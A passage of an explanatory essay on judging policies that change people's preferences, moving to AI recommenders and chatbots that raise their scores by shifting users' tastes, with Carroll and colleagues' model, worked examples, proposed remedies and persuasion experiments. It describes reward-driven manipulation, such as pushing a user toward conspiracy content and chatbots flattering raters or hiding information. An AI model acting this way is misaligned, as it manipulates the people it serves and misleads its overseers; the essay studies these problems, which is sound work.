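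The range limits how far the government may go. If the trial suggested that the appliance was worth €100 to people, the government could act on that result, because €100 lies between −€250 and €250. But if people valued the appliance at less than zero in every condition, including the one the rule would create, the government should not impose the rule for their own good, however favourable the trial. The article's reason doesn't depend on welfare: policies meant to benefit people are legitimate only if they fit what those people care about.

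*A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) opposes Kraut's view. If a person's welfare consists in getting what she would want when informed, then once the economist knows all her informed preferences, there are no further facts about her welfare to learn from a trial. The range might still describe her, but more evidence could not narrow it.

### Has the range solved the problem?

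The article acknowledges that the range is largely a new way of describing the problem, but defends it as practical because it keeps preferences useful. In the invented city, the range gives much the same result as the rule that every self must agree. By the earlier figures, the ban is worth between −$40 and $30 a year to the average resident, so the council still can't tell from her preferences whether to impose it.

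The new description also fits some people better than others. It is natural to call Simon's preference vague, because he may never have settled what a football match is worth to him. But a resident who firmly supports cars at t and firmly supports the ban ten years later has held two clear views, and calling them one wide preference leaves out the disagreement between them.

Still, a range can show when the disagreement doesn't matter. Suppose each efficient appliance also prevents €400 of damage to other people. Adding this to both ends of the range gives a total benefit between €150 and €650, so the government can require the appliance without deciding how its buyers should weigh losses. If the appliance prevented only €100 of damage, the total would be between −€150 and €350, and the government would still have to decide. Climate policies are meant mainly to prevent harm to others, so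 many of them may have a positive total at both ends of the range even if they change people's tastes a great deal. The car-free city is a harder case, because most of the benefits and losses fall on the residents whose preferences the ban would change.

The range gives people the least protection from the policies that can change them most. A publicity campaign might make buyers so proud of the appliance that they valued it at €2,000. This would raise the top of the range from €250 to €2,000, and the government could then act on a much higher estimate of the benefit. Bernheim and Rangel's test would exclude the new valuation if it rested on false claims, but a campaign could make buyers proud without making any false claims. An evaluator who uses ranges therefore needs a separate rule about methods of influence.

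Applying the range to large policies is also technically difficult. For the carbon-tax model, the article uses one utility function for each level of appreciation that a policy might produce. Both ends of the appliance's range are measured in euros, but these utility functions have no common unit. The economist would need another method, such as equivalent income, to make the ends of the range comparable.

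### Life satisfaction, health and capabilities

Mattauch and Hepburn suggest that evaluators might instead use measures that don't depend on preferences, and they pay most attention to how satisfied people say they are with their lives. A change in tastes causes no special problem for this standard. If a tram makes people like walking, and walking makes them happier, the evaluator counts the happiness. People's answers also agree with other signs of how they are doing. Those who report greater well-being smile more genuinely, seem happier to their friends and are less likely to kill themselves.

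Adler (2013) argues in *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy* that these surveys are poor evidence of whether people are getting what they want, partly because people want things besides states of mind. For example, a woman may want a glacier to survive after her death, and no question about her satisfaction with life can show whether it will. This is an objection to using surveys as a proxy for preferences. Someone who thinks that welfare is happiness can accept it and say that the woman cares about the glacier, but that its survival after her death doesn't affect her welfare.

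Policy may also change the standard people use when they report their satisfaction. Berggren (2026), in *Happiness, Higher Wants, and Policy Evaluation*, argues that schools and other institutions can improve people's lives while raising their expectations. Suppose people report how far their lives exceed their aspirations. Without a school reform, a typical pupil grows up to have a life she would score at 6 and an aspiration of 5, so she reports a satisfaction of 1. With the reform, her life and her aspiration both score 8, so she reports 0. A government that relied on these reports would conclude that the reform had made her worse off.

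Berggren's result depends on the assumption that cultivating one's tastes is valuable in itself, beyond any happiness it brings. Someone who rejects this could reply that a person who is never satisfied has a worse life, whatever her taste in music. But even if the assumption is wrong, surveys still have a problem, because two people who give the same answer may have very different lives. Surveys can also miss a loss when expectations fall. If a government made flights unaffordable and people gradually stopped hoping to see the world, satisfaction might recover completely, and the survey would show no lasting loss. Berggren recommends that governments also measure how people's expectations are changing, along with signs of meaning and personal growth. An evaluator could then at least tell whether satisfaction had recovered because life improved or because people expected less.

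Mattauch and Hepburn also worry that happiness is hard to forecast. Some of its causes are biological, but many are cultural, and little is known about how those will develop. A planner may know what makes commuters happy today but not what will in fifty years. Even with happiness as her fixed standard, she can't yet tell which design will score well.

The more familiar objection is paternalism. People may knowingly choose a demanding career or a large family over a happier life, and officials who judge policies by happiness overrule them. Judging policies by willingness to pay avoids this. In *Miswanting*, Sunstein (2026) values that standard partly because it respects people's autonomy and doesn't force them to buy things they don't think are worth the money. Mattauch and Hepburn reply that governments can't avoid shaping preferences. Every street plan influences what people come to want,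 and a government that ignores this leaves the existing influences in place. Konc and colleagues add that special interests may shape preferences for their own benefit if the public never debates how preferences form.

These replies show that staying neutral is impossible, but they don't show that officials may choose the standard. A government can accept that its streets will influence people and still let them decide what a good life is. The public debate that Konc and colleagues recommend would help make a choice legitimate, although people would enter it with the preferences they have at the time. The charge of paternalism is weaker if officials use life satisfaction only to choose between options that people would favour under some conditions, as the 2026 article proposes. In the appliance example, officials would choose between two of the buyer's valuations rather than replace both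 with their own.

Health is easier to defend as a fixed standard than happiness, because hardly anyone stops wanting to avoid heart disease when their tastes change. A man who loves beef and the vegetarian he might become can agree that a lower risk of early death is good for him, but they may disagree about how much pleasure to give up for it. An evaluator can therefore use mortality figures to show what a change of diet would gain, but needs more than those figures to decide whether to tax meat.

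Sen and Nussbaum's capabilities cover more of life than health or happiness. They include being able to get to work, breathe clean air and meet friends, and they count regardless of what residents have grown used to. But Mattauch and Hepburn point out that an evaluator still has to weigh these abilities against one another. If officials set one scale of weights for everybody, they can again be accused of paternalism. If each person sets her own, the evaluation depends once more on preferences that may change. Nussbaum's list avoids a single scale by setting a basic level for each capability, but it gives little help with trade-offs above that level.

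Mattauch and Hepburn find measures that don't depend on preferences more useful for long-term policy than the preferences people reveal by their choices, but not entirely satisfactory. They think fundamental preferences may also prove useful once somebody learns how to identify them. In the new district, a planner could use a list of capabilities to reject any design that left people who can't drive with no way to reach a hospital. If both designs passed, she would still have to decide how much privacy was worth giving up for exercise, and the residents' answer would depend on which design she built.

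## Automated systems that score better by changing their users

Many automated systems adapt to win more approval. A planner who builds a new district changes people's tastes as a by-product, but her trams don't adapt in this way. A recommender system, which selects posts or videos for someone's feed, tries out selections on many people, and its engineers train it to repeat whatever scores highly, usually on clicks or viewing time. If some selections raise later scores by changing what people want, training will favour those selections, though nobody intended it.

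*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) explains why a recommender system scores higher with some user preferences than with others. A service may have more material for one taste than for another, people with strong tastes engage more than people with mild ones, and users with predictable tastes are easier to serve. The system can exploit this without any concept of a preference, because it needs only training data in which some sequences of videos led to more viewing than others.

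The same can happen with an assistant that talks to its user. Alice, who has health problems, asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If its engineers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than urging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and is content, though this outcome would have horrified her when she made her original request.

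### A model in which actions change the person

Alice's case comes from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which extends the standard model for this kind of training. In that model, the world is in some state $s$, the system takes an action $a$, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function $R$ gives the step a numerical score. The goal of training is to find the strategy with the highest expected total score.

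The extended model adds $\theta$, which stands for whatever in the person's mind affects how she scores the system's actions. Each action can now change both the world and the person:

$$P(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t), \qquad R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

The expression on the left is the probability of the next state and the next $\theta$, given the current ones and the action. The expression on the right is the score Alice would give the step if her outlook were $\theta$. Since any step can be scored under any $\theta$, the model can represent what Alice would think next year of what the assistant does today.

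A change in $\theta$ is not always a change in preference, because $\theta$ also covers beliefs and moods. Carroll and colleagues group all three together because engineers infer what people want from clicks and ratings, which don't separate a preference from a false belief or a bad mood.

To define influence, they use a baseline in which the system does nothing. Let $\pi_0$ be the strategy of always doing nothing, and let $H$ be the number of steps. A strategy $\pi$ influences the person if

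$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_0),$$

which means that her outlook is likely to develop differently from how it would have developed without the system. There is an influence incentive if every best-scoring strategy influences her. The definition includes side effects as well as changes that raise the score directly, and it doesn't imply that the influence is bad.

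Using inaction as a baseline requires deciding what counts as inaction. A feed has to show something, so an empty screen would be a strange baseline. In a news example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary articles as inaction, because a site that ranks by readers' votes would probably show those. They admit this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

At each step in their main example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and if the system then does nothing, he returns to his original outlook. His scores for a single step depend on his outlook at the time:

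| | Bob's original preferences | His preferences as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| The system does nothing | 10 | −100 |
| The system exposes him | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system acts three times. The total for each strategy depends on whose preferences count:

| Preferences that score each step | Expose him every time | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Those he has at that moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |
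| Those he had at the start | −300 | 30 |
| Those he has at the end | 300 | 30 |

Engineers who add up a user's reactions as they occur are using the rule in the first row. Under constant exposure, the system loses 100 once, then earns 100 per step because the man now enjoys what it shows him. Over $H$ steps, constant exposure earns $100(H-2)$ and doing nothing earns $10H$, so exposure scores higher when $H$ is at least 3.

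The step at which exposure gives the higher total depends on the scale of the later scores. Dividing all the conspiracy theorist's scores by five leaves his preferences the same but delays that step to the thirteenth. A defender of momentary scores might reply that if Bob hated the prospect of becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would have scored exposure far below −100. But if Bob can lower his score to prevent the change, his later self can raise its own to justify it, and neither adjustment has a natural limit.

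A system that maximizes momentary scores can act even against a preference that never changes. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a person in her ordinary state scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Once influenced, she scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20, so she prefers inaction in both states. Yet over three steps, inaction earns 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns $0 + 20 + 25 = 45$. The system gains only by making her easier to please. Subtracting 20 from both scores she gives once influenced leaves her preferences the same but removes the incentive to influence her.

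Scoring by Bob's initial preferences protects him, but only because he starts with an outlook that most people would want to preserve. If engineers record his preferences after he has become a conspiracy theorist, the best-scoring strategy is to keep showing him conspiracy content. If he then recovers by chance, the system will draw him back. Asking him for his preferences again from time to time may not help, because as a conspiracy theorist he would ask for more of that content.

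### The same numbers with a personal trainer

Carroll and colleagues then use the same numbers in a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. When tired, she scores being nudged at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has energy, she scores being nudged at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired.

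Many people who would protect Bob would also nudge Diana, although some would call that paternalistic. If protecting Bob and nudging Diana are both right, no rule based only on the scores and probabilities can give the right answer in both cases. One reply is that the model omits whatever makes the cases different, such as whether the influence works by deception. Carroll and colleagues accept that the model is incomplete, but doubt that designers could include everything relevant. A social media feed might affect people's hobbies, travel plans and politics, and the designers would have to judge each kind of influence.

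### The reluctant poet

A system scored by a person's initial preferences can still have a reason to change their later ones. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a case adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it. His AI assistant could serve that initial preference by motivating him to pursue it, though the life wouldn't make him happy and he would dislike being a poet if he became one.

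If we judge the assistant's actions by the user's initial preferences, it should push him into poetry and keep encouraging him. But living as a poet turns him against poetry, and he then scores each step at −10, or −1,000 over a hundred steps. The recommendation would be the same however miserable he became, because none of his later scores count.

Someone could still defend the recommendation. Derek wanted to be a poet knowing that it wouldn't make him happy, so his ambition may be one of the ideals that, as Bykvist argued, don't depend on a person's continuing to hold them. But that argument about Derek's ambition doesn't support keeping people to whatever they wanted when a company collected its training data.

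### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to score a system when preferences can change.

| Objective | Whose preferences it uses | What it rewards | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each step | Satisfaction as it occurs | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final | The person's at the end, applied to every step | Approval in retrospect | Exposes Bob even if there is only one step |
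| Initial | The person's at the start, applied to every step | Carrying out her original wishes | Can lock her in, or make her miserable like Derek |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had at each step if the system had done nothing | What she would have come to want anyway | Gives up on improving on the baseline, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each step, provided they develop as they would under inaction | Satisfaction without influence | Rules out welcome changes and often permits little but inaction |
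| Myopic | The person's at the present step only | Immediate satisfaction | Can favour clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged | One set that the designers consider correct | Satisfying that set | Requires a moral choice, and can still move her away from that set |
| ParetoUD | Every set that she could come to have | Improvements on inaction that every set accepts | Often permits only inaction |

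Several rows resemble rules that the council considered. The initial objective is a form of the before-rule, and the final objective is a form of the after-rule. The faults of these rules have more effect in an automated system because it can search many actions for one that exploits them.

Carroll and colleagues also match the objectives to methods engineers already use, though the matches depend on simplifying assumptions. Training a recommender to maximise clicks over time comes closest to the real-time objective. Learning a user's preferences once and then training a system on them comes closest to the initial objective. Companies usually train chatbots by having people compare finished answers. This resembles the final objective because raters judge an answer after it has affected them, so a chatbot can score well by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

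One invented example of each failure is enough to show that it is possible, but these examples don't show how often a real system would behave this way.

### Permitting only what every self accepts

ParetoUD applies a form of unanimity across selves, with inaction as the default. Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the total score that a person with outlook $\theta$ would expect from strategy $\pi$. The system may use $\pi$ only if

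$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_0) \quad \text{for every } \theta \text{ she could come to have.}$$

The system must choose a strategy that passes, and any other passing strategy that is better according to one outlook must be worse according to another. Like unanimity, this rule doesn't require measuring the outlooks' preferences on a common scale.

It permits some influence. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and would remain stuck without help. Taylor while stuck, Taylor as a cook and Taylor as a teacher all agree that staying stuck is worst. An AI system may therefore encourage either career, although the cook and the teacher disagree about which is better.

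Only inaction passes for Bob, because each exposure replaces a 10 with a −100 by his original preferences, so even one exposure makes a strategy worse than inaction. For the same reason, the trainer is never allowed to nudge Diana. More capable systems can face more vetoes, because the rule gives a veto to every outlook that a system is able to produce. If the trainer could also talk Diana into despising exercise, the Diana who despised it would have a veto too.

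Carroll and colleagues suggest that if a system can do nothing that is clearly good, designers should perhaps ask whether to build it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which builds on their model, objects that such caution makes the rule trivial unless designers add an account of how to evaluate changes in preferences. It holds that influence is unavoidable and not bad in itself. The objection is reasonable for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, whose users come to it in order to change. But designers would then have to decide which changes are good, the question that ParetoUD was meant to avoid.

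### Planning further ahead, or less far

Since exposing Bob produces a net gain only from the third step on, engineers could try training a system that looks just two steps ahead. A shorter planning horizon can remove the incentive to influence users, because the system may not have time to change them or the change may not have time to earn back the reward lost in making it.

Carroll and colleagues also prove that long horizons create a risk of influence under the real-time objective. Their theorem covers cases with two possible outlooks, no element of chance, and no way to reverse the change. If the person's long-run average score per step is higher after the change than it could be without it, influence scores best once the horizon is long enough, because the higher average eventually outweighs any one-time loss from causing the change.

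But some influence raises a system's score only in the short term. Clickbait, a headline that promises more than the article delivers, wins a click now but disillusions readers, so they click less later. A system that optimizes only for the next click will choose clickbait, while one that optimizes over a longer period may avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. A longer horizon might remove clickbait but also reward the system for building a habit that keeps people watching.

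Influence can also outscore inaction at medium horizons only. In one of their examples, inaction scores 1 per step, while influence loses 10 in each of the first two steps and then scores 9, 8, 7 and so on.

| Steps planned | Influence | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |

Influencing users scores better at lengths of 6 to 15 steps and worse at every other length. Engineers who found no influence at 5 or 20 steps could easily miss that it occurs in between.

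A system's real horizon can also be longer than it looks. In 2016, YouTube's recommender picked videos one at a time but scored each by the predicted length of the viewing session. Carroll and colleagues argue that if engineers repeatedly retrain such a system on the sessions it has produced, and its predictions are accurate enough, it will come to behave like one that plans over the whole session. They add that real services are messier than this argument assumes.

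### Putting preferences into the state

Another technical suggestion is to treat the user's outlook as part of the state of the world. The reward function is then a single fixed function of $(s, \theta)$, so the standard model applies again.

The designer still has to say which $\theta$ scores each step. If she uses the person's outlook at that step, she has adopted the real-time objective, which turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If she doesn't specify one, she has no objective. Carroll and colleagues prove that any problem that scores whole histories can be rewritten as an ordinary one with a fixed reward function if the state includes the history. A designer can therefore always restore a fixed function, as economists do with $U(c, s)$, but she must first choose whose preferences count.

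### Predicting and penalising shifts

Carroll and colleagues proposed a practical remedy in 2022. Before releasing a recommender, its designers would predict how it would change people's preferences, compare the predicted changes with changes they consider safe, and penalise the difference during training.

To make the prediction, the designers train a model on records of what users saw and chose. The model learns to estimate a user's preferences after each choice. The designers can then simulate how a user would respond to a new recommender over time. They generate the recommender's selections, predict the user's response, add both to her history and repeat.

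They suggest two safe points of comparison, the user's initial preferences and the preferences she would develop if the feed were random. The recommender's score is then the sum of three ratings of how engaging its selections are, one by each of these sets of preferences and one by the preferences it induces.

They tested this on simulated users, who adjusted their tastes as in Bernheim and colleagues' theory of chosen preferences. The table gives the average totals over a simulated session.

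| Recommender | Induced preferences | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the recommender that planned ahead pushed users towards similar tastes that made their choices more predictable. The penalty largely stopped this, but it also reduced engagement, measured by users' current preferences, by about 30 per cent, a loss that a company paid by the click might not accept.

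In practice, designers would have to rely on the learned model of users. When Carroll and colleagues trained the penalised recommender on that model alone, it did almost as well with the simulated users (5.48, 5.61 and 4.43). The model was less reliable for judging a recommender without the penalty. It estimated a combined score of 8.91 for one whose true score was 6.33, and so underestimated the harm, but it still ranked the recommenders correctly.

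The simulation was deliberately built so that some tastes gave the recommender higher scores than others, so these results show that the method can work when there is manipulation to prevent. Real users may change in more complicated ways, and designers would need to know how people's choices depend on their preferences. A random feed is also an odd standard for natural development because, although it removes the recommender's selection, someone who saw random videos for a year would pick up tastes from them.

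### Asking users how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that the penalty doesn't distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones. One of them dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that taught him to enjoy them would help him, but a penalty on departures from his initial or random-feed preferences would discourage it from doing so.

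They propose that recommenders learn such meta-preferences, including preferences about what may cause a change. An earlier article, *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022), also distinguished permissible preference change from manipulation. A recommender that could predict how a film would affect a user's tastes could ask for her consent before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. It could also show her what it has inferred, such as a fondness for 1970s musicals, and let her correct it.

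This kind of consent depends on the same predictions as the penalty, so the two remedies work better together. Users would also have to predict how much they would like their new tastes, which the research on projection bias suggests people do badly.

Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could try to change users' meta-preferences first and then change their preferences with permission. They think meta-preferences are more stable than preferences, but they leave open how easily a recommender could shift them. A system rewarded for obtaining consent would have an incentive to try. Designers could reduce the risk by asking users about their meta-preferences before they start using the service, and by not counting consent in the system's score. But relying on those early answers, like the before-rule, could block changes that users would come to value.

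### Norms for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton, recommends that a system serving someone in a particular role follow the norms appropriate to that role, and that a general-purpose assistant follow the ideal of a good assistant. Under this proposal, neither system needs to satisfy its user's preferences as such.

They argue that existing methods already work more like this than engineers usually say. When a company pays people to compare a chatbot's answers, the raters usually apply criteria that suit the task rather than say what they would want as users.

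This approach has an advantage that none of the eight objectives has by itself. A norm against flattering users still applies after a user comes to enjoy flattery. The approach also lets designers treat Bob and Diana differently, even though their scores are identical, because people expect a trainer to push clients who have asked for help but don't expect a news service to convert its readers.

But somebody has to write the norms, and the role of a video feed is much less settled than the role of a doctor. The norms can also change as people grow used to the systems. For example, guests might stop expecting privacy in a room with a voice assistant. And a norm doesn't remove the incentive to influence people if engineers enforce it through ratings. Even when raters are told to penalise flattery, a chatbot can score well by flattering them in ways they don't notice.

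### Experiments with feeds and writing assistants

Bob, Derek and the simulated users are invented, so they can't show how much real systems change people. Experiments on social media feeds come closer. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reordered the feeds of 1,256 consenting users of X for ten days. Some users saw more posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and others saw fewer. This altered affective polarisation, which is hostility between supporters of opposing parties. Exposure to such posts also immediately made people sadder and angrier. Ten days is too short to tell whether the posts changed people's attitudes lastingly or only put them in a bad mood for a while.

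*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ways of ranking posts on 9,386 adults, whom survey companies recruited between July and October 2024. Four aimed to reduce polarisation, for example by challenging political stereotypes, and the fifth added news. The study combined records of participants' activity on the platforms with several waves of surveys, and it reports that ranking can reduce polarisation without lowering engagement. If so, a feed that makes people more hostile and one that makes them less hostile may get almost the same score on a company's usual measure. Training on engagement alone would then neither reliably push people towards hostility nor protect them from it.

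Writing assistants influence people while they are putting their views into words. *Reactive Writers* (2026) studied an assistant built to take a side on whether social media is good or bad for society. Its users spent less effort recalling their own ideas and more evaluating and developing the assistant's. Earlier experiments had found that biased suggestions shift both what people write and the attitudes they report afterwards. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites evidence that longer suggestions have more influence. It also cites research finding that entrenched attitudes, such as implicit biases, may shift briefly but rarely change for good.

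### How persuasive are chatbots?

The largest effects come from conversations in which researchers instruct a chatbot to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic.

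| Persuader | Shift towards the proposal, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching (second experiment) | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 13 to 14 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the proposals, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking with an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with a human.

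The advantage came mainly from how much information the AI systems provided. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to the length and speed of human replies, it did no better than the coached debaters. In another experiment, AI systems were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

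People gave their second rating as soon as the conversation ended, so these figures measure an immediate effect. That effect may not last, since Kiley and Vaisey found in panel data that many changes in adults' answers were temporary. But few of those adults probably spent the time between interviews with a persuader of this kind.

### Changed opinions and changed values

A 13-point shift in opinion on a policy proposal may come from new beliefs rather than new values. For example, someone who has always cared about hospital waiting times may come to support a proposal after hearing ten claims that it would shorten them.

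Other findings favour this explanation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which the amount of factual information in a chatbot's answers mattered more than tailoring them to the individual. It also describes experiments by Lin and colleagues in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which chatbots persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence. In the 2026 experiments, the AI systems' advantage over humans was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points against 5.4).

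Researchers could test the explanation by correcting the false claims afterwards and seeing whether opinions went back to what they were. They could also ask people on several dates how much of one good they would give up for another, such as shorter waiting times for lower taxes. If those answers changed while beliefs about the facts stayed the same, the chatbot would have changed something closer to a value.

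A system that changes what users believe needs a different remedy from one that changes what they care about. Designers can require a chatbot to be accurate, but that doesn't help if months of conversation leave someone well informed and caring about different things.

### From capacity to deployed systems

Researchers told the AI systems to persuade people in the persuasion experiments and chose the ranking changes themselves in the feed experiments. The experiments show that such systems can influence people, but not that ordinary training has led a commercial system to influence them because doing so raises its score.

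Some real-world influence is deliberate. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. In these cases a person has chosen the aim, so the system doesn't need its own incentive to influence people.

There is less evidence for unintended influence. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how far recommenders manipulate preferences. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues cited flattery by chatbots and clickbait as documented behaviour that fits their model, but left open whether commercial recommenders that plan ahead have learned harmful long-term strategies. The Facebook experiment showed that a break from a platform can lower the value people put on it. This doesn't show that an algorithm had raised that value, because a break from coffee, which no algorithm optimises,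 might have the same effect.

To show that training on a score caused the influence, researchers would have to assign people at random to systems that differ only in their training objective or in how far ahead they plan. They would then survey these people for months and compare their preferences with those of a group that used neither system. If the system that planned further ahead moved people towards tastes that earned it more clicks, that would be good evidence of an influence incentive at work. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* changed what thousands of people saw on real platforms and surveyed them repeatedly, which suggests that much of this is feasible.
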